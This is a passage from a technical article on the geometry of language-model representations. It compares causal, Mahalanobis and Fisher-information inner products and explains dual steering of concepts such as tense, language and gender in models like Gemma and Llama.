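| Differences between unembedding vectors | Σ, over the vocabulary | Σ⁻¹ |
| Differences between context vectors | Σ, over the vocabulary | Σ |
| Probes on hidden states | C, over the test data | C |

An unembedding direction γ_W fits both the first and last rows because it also works as a probe on context vectors. If Σ and the covariance C of the context vectors are both diag(4, 1), the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a causal cosine of −0.6 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.6.

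Both values are correct, but the causal cosine describes the vocabulary, while the Mahalanobis cosine describes a collection of texts. The causal inner product is designed to exclude correlations in text, such as French text being mostly about men, but anyone predicting how a gender probe will behave on French text needs to include them.

### How far does a small step move the prediction?

A third measure comes from information geometry, which measures distance between probability distributions instead of vectors. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) use it to continue the work on the causal inner product.

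Let p(y) be the model's current probability for token y, and add a small vector δ to the context vector. Each logit changes by δ'γ(y), so the new probability q(y) is p(y)exp(δ'γ(y)), divided by the average of exp(δ'γ) under p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is the average of log(p/q) under p, so

KL = log [average of exp(δ'γ)] − average of δ'γ.

Write t for δ'γ minus its average. The formula becomes KL = log [average of exp(t)]. For small t, exp(t) is about 1 + t + t²/2, and t averages zero, which gives

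KL ≈ ½ × average of t² = ½δ'F(λ)δ.

Here F(λ), the Fisher information matrix, is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The divergence is therefore about half the variance of the change in the logits, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*.

At λ = 0, every token has the same probability and F(0) = Σ. The causal inner product for context vectors therefore measures how sensitive the output is when the next-token distribution is uniform. In practice, a model usually puts most of the probability on a few tokens, and F(λ) is then very different from Σ.

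A fixed inner product can't capture how the effect of a step depends on the context. Consider the toy model with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). Adding (0, 1) to a context vector λ raises the logits of both French words by 1. At λ = 0, the approximate divergence between the word distributions before and after this step is 0.125. At λ = (0, −10), where the two English words have almost all the probability, it is only about 0.00002. The effect is over 5,000 times smaller in the second case, but the step's size under Σ is the same in both.

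Park and colleagues make a similar criticism of the earlier steering tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma, which measured log odds. Even if the log odds of "King" over "king" stay the same, the probabilities of both words can change, because other tokens may gain or lose probability.

### Dual steering

A probe and a context vector are different kinds of vector, so a probe can't be added directly to a context vector to change the model's output. The two kinds coincide only under Euclidean geometry. Dual steering uses F(λ) to convert one into the other.

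Let φ(λ) be the average unembedding vector under the current prediction. A small step Δλ changes φ by about F(λ)Δλ. To steer with a probe β, the method moves φ in the direction of β, which means solving

F(λ)Δλ = εβ

for a small ε, taking the step, and recomputing F at the new λ. The earlier steering rule, λ_W = Σ⁻¹γ_W, solves the same equation with F fixed at its value for λ = 0.

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches a given probe output β'λ = c with the smallest possible divergence from the original prediction. The gradient of that divergence at λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), where λ₀ is the starting point. At the minimum, no move that keeps β'λ fixed can reduce the divergence, so the gradient must be parallel to β.

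Under a further assumption, the method also changes unrelated choices as little as possible. After "He is my", for example, steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". The assumption is that the probe output fully determines how probability is split within pairs like "father" and "mother", and that the split is the same for every pair. Park and colleagues found that the first part does not strictly hold in practice.

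F(λ) is often nearly singular. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", those tokens' unembedding vectors don't vary between male and female, so the equation may have no solution. Adding a small constant to each diagonal entry of F(λ) makes it solvable. The first steps then spread probability over more tokens until the concept varies enough to steer. To save computation, the method uses only the 20,000 most probable tokens at each step.

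The experiments used Google's Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches text with images. In Gemma, the team steered verbs towards the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense, and English words towards French. They compared dual steering with adding the probe to the context vector. Both methods raised the probability of the target concept to nearly 1, but dual steering changed the rest of the distribution less. For a context ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while adding the probe shifted much of it to the word "to" along the way.

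Adding a vector directly also sometimes worked well, especially when the vector was the difference between the two groups' average context vectors. The older theory predicts this, because the difference estimates the context direction λ_W, which is already the right kind of vector to add. The experiments did not include steering with Σ⁻¹β, so they don't show how much recomputing F improves on using the fixed Σ.

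A similar mismatch may have affected the truthfulness experiments. Ying and colleagues added probe directions to a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the log odds of correct answers over incorrect ones. Adding probes for specific domains raised the log odds by 0.05 on average, while adding a probe that detected truth in every domain lowered them by 0.07. They suggest that the general probe mixes several directions and that only the specific ones affect the output. They did not convert the probes with F or any similar matrix before adding them.

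### Averaging two predictions

Even the midpoint between two context vectors depends on the geometry. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.19, and another swaps the two cities' probabilities. Averaging the context vectors averages the logits, so each token's new probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its two old ones. "The" rises to 0.52 and each city gets 0.24. Averaging φ instead gives roughly the average of the two predictions, with each city at about 0.40 and "the" at 0.19.

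The first midpoint favours what the two contexts have in common, and the second keeps what either context allows. In MetaCLIP-2, the first midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" raised the probability of a picture of a black-and-white dog. No fixed inner product can produce both midpoints, because the straight line between two context vectors is the same under every inner product.

### The same idea in the middle layers

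The Fisher matrix extends to hidden states, where the proofs about Σ don't apply. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the context vector with respect to a hidden state, a small change δ in that hidden state changes the output by about ½δ'J'F(λ)Jδ. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared this prediction with the measured divergence in 99 cases across 11 models. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22.

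*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same matrix to steer three verb forms in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Replacing it with the identity matrix, which gives the Euclidean inner product, increased the unwanted change by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2, 1.8 in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen. The Llama and Qwen figures cover only early and middle layers. The identity matrix still did better in about 30% of the Llama cases.

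### Should all tokens count equally?

Σ weights every token equally, although "the" is about 1.7 million times as frequent in English as "isotropy". *Zipfian Whitening* argues for weighting by frequency. An unweighted average is natural for most data, where each row is one observation, but each row in a table of word vectors represents a word that may occur once or a million times.

The paper whitened several sets of vectors with each kind of weighting and tested them on STS-B, a benchmark of human similarity ratings for sentence pairs. GloVe is a set of word vectors based on co-occurrence counts.

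| Vectors | Unprocessed | Whitened, equal weights | Whitened, frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT | 63.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa | 60.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

Frequency weighting makes common words contribute more to the mean and covariance, so whitening removes more of what those words share, and the rarer, more informative words stand out. This helps when averaging word vectors into a sentence embedding, but the benchmark doesn't test concept directions.

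Weighting all words equally keeps correlations caused by word frequency out of the causal inner product. In the toy model, suppose "king" and "queen" each have a frequency of 0.4, "roi" 0.15 and "reine" 0.05. Weighting by frequency raises the causal cosine between gender and language from 0 to 0.20, only because the French text is mostly about men.

The drawback of equal weighting is that rare tokens dominate Σ. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) finds that rare tokens also tend to have more variable vectors in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, where the correlation between log frequency and variability is about −0.5. Σ may therefore depend heavily on word fragments that the model seldom predicts.

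Frequency weighting does not give the average of F(λ) either. If a model's predictions match token frequencies on average, then

frequency-weighted covariance = average of F(λ) + covariance of φ(λ) across contexts.

Suppose half the contexts in the toy model are firmly English, half are firmly French, and all leave gender open. Each F(λ) then has variance for gender but almost none for language. The frequency-weighted covariance has variance for both, because the average prediction φ differs between English and French contexts. It would therefore overstate how much a small step towards French changes the output in either kind of context.

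### One fixed measure, or one for each task?

The main advantage of a fixed inner product is comparable results. Marinov and colleagues could place 28 language pairs in one space because they used a single covariance matrix for all of them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* likewise fits the whitening once on Gemma's full vocabulary and reuses it for every WordNet tree. Σ also requires no texts or labels, and it is usually easier to invert than F(λ).

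Some methods need one geometry for the whole vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a single dictionary of features and describes each vector as a combination of a few of them. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that features learned from unwhitened unembedding vectors had no coherent meaning, unlike those from whitened ones. This finding is based on inspecting examples, but it supports whitening with a fixed Σ when training sparse autoencoders on these vectors.

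A measure that depends on the task or context is better for questions that also depend on the task or context. However, its values apply only to the data or prediction used to define the measure. Two probes can have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.9 on one dataset and 0 on another, so their similarity has to be stated for a particular dataset.

Σ, C and F(λ) all give measures that are independent of the arbitrary matrix A when used on the correct side, so this requirement isn't enough to choose between them. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions, is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

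Averaging F(λ) over a chosen set of contexts is a compromise. Entesari and colleagues average it for each position in a response, then keep it fixed while they search for steering vectors that improve a reward. They prove that this approximates the full effect of steering on the response when the steering is small, but not when it is large.

Picozzi averaged the hidden-layer version over four reference prompts and used it to learn steering updates from four separate training prompts. The updates had the intended average effect on eight new prompts in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength. They changed the model's output on the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than Euclidean updates did, and at least 2 times less than updates that used a Fisher matrix from the training prompts alone. The average should therefore include the contexts whose output one wants to preserve.
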